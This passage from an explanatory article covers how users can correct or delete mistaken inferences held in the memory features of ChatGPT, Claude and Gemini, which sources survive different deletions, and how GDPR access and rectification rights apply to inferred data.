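Clearing a wrong guess about a user can be better than keeping it, even when the agent has nothing to replace it with. If Robin wrote only "I'm not a finance manager", the agent would have no correct job to store, but it could still help with her payroll. Many requests don't depend on the user's job, whereas a benchmark question always requires an answer. If the stored assumption is a payroll deadline, the agent should show the old date, mark it as doubtful and ask for the correct one, because it can't do the task without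 a date.

MEchoBench also supplied labels for each record's ancestry and whether it was still valid. A real system would have to record ancestry itself, by passing a family label from each retrieved record to anything the agent writes from it. Li and colleagues also replayed saved search results instead of running FPA in a live memory system, so the experiment doesn't show whether better answers would lead to better notes.

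### What users can correct and delete

Users of commercial assistants usually can't see source families or mark records as replaced, but they can edit what the product shows them and delete some of the sources behind it.

In ChatGPT, Robin can type a correction into the memory summary, edit a saved memory or tell ChatGPT in a conversation that something is wrong. A correct answer in the next chat doesn't prove that the summary has changed, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, including the one where she made the correction. If she then deleted that chat while the summary still listed her old job, the mistake could return. She should read the summary before deleting anything, although it doesn't list everything ChatGPT may use.

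ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is a weak remedy for a wrong guess. According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to the information but leaves the source in place. If ChatGPT has wrongly guessed that a user manages a finance team, it could stop mentioning the team and still write its explanations for a manager.

Claude lists its memory by topic, and Robin can edit or delete each topic or ask for a change in conversation. Anthropic says the change applies from the next conversation. Each project has a separate memory, though, so a correction in one project presumably won't fix a wrong claim elsewhere. Corrections don't enter memory if they are made while memory is paused, in an incognito chat, or in one of ChatGPT's temporary chats.

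Gemini has an editable list of saved information, which Google calls "Personal context". Removing something Gemini learned from a connected app takes more work. As of March 2026, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app.

Deleting one source often leaves another:

| Action | What remains |
|---|---|
| Delete a ChatGPT conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
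| Delete a saved memory in ChatGPT | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turn off ChatGPT's memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Delete a Claude conversation | The memory entries made from it |
| Delete a topic in Claude's memory | Past chats, which Claude can search on paid plans unless the user turns this off |
| Delete a Gemini chat | The same information in a connected app |
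| Disconnect an app from Gemini | The same information in past chats |

In Claude's older memory, which Anthropic still describes for some Enterprise users, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary, but in the newer version it doesn't. A user who learned the old rule might wrongly think that deleting the payroll chats had removed "finance manager".

Deleting Robin's original messages also makes correction harder, because the agent needs them to rebuild its summary. If her aim is privacy, she should delete the chats along with the memories. If she only wants the agent to stop calling her a finance manager, it is better to correct the memory first and keep the messages until the correction has held.

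Some controls help users test whether a correction has worked. ChatGPT's temporary chats can read existing memories but never create or update them, so Robin can ask for a biography without adding to the record. In Gemini, she can regenerate a personalised answer without personalisation and compare the two. Google still saves a Gemini chat with personalisation turned off and can use it to personalise later ones, so a test that shouldn't affect later chats needs a temporary chat instead. Anthropic's audit logs don't record members' individual memory edits in Claude, so an organisation that needs proof of a correction has to keep its own before-and-after copies.

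### Rights over inferred data

In the European Union, users can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to cover an agent's guesses about them. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

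The right of access lets Robin ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about her. The ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their stored memories this way. If the data didn't come from her, she can also ask for any available information about its source. The right to rectification lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and it must pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

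These rights are easiest to apply to a guess that the system recorded as fact. Robin can show that "Robin is a finance manager" is false. But if the record says "The agent inferred on 3 March that Robin might be a finance manager", it is arguably accurate, and she may have a better case for asking the organisation to erase the inference than to correct it. The law also doesn't specify how to find paraphrases such as "manages finances", so an organisation that never recorded where its notes came from may struggle to show that it has corrected every one.
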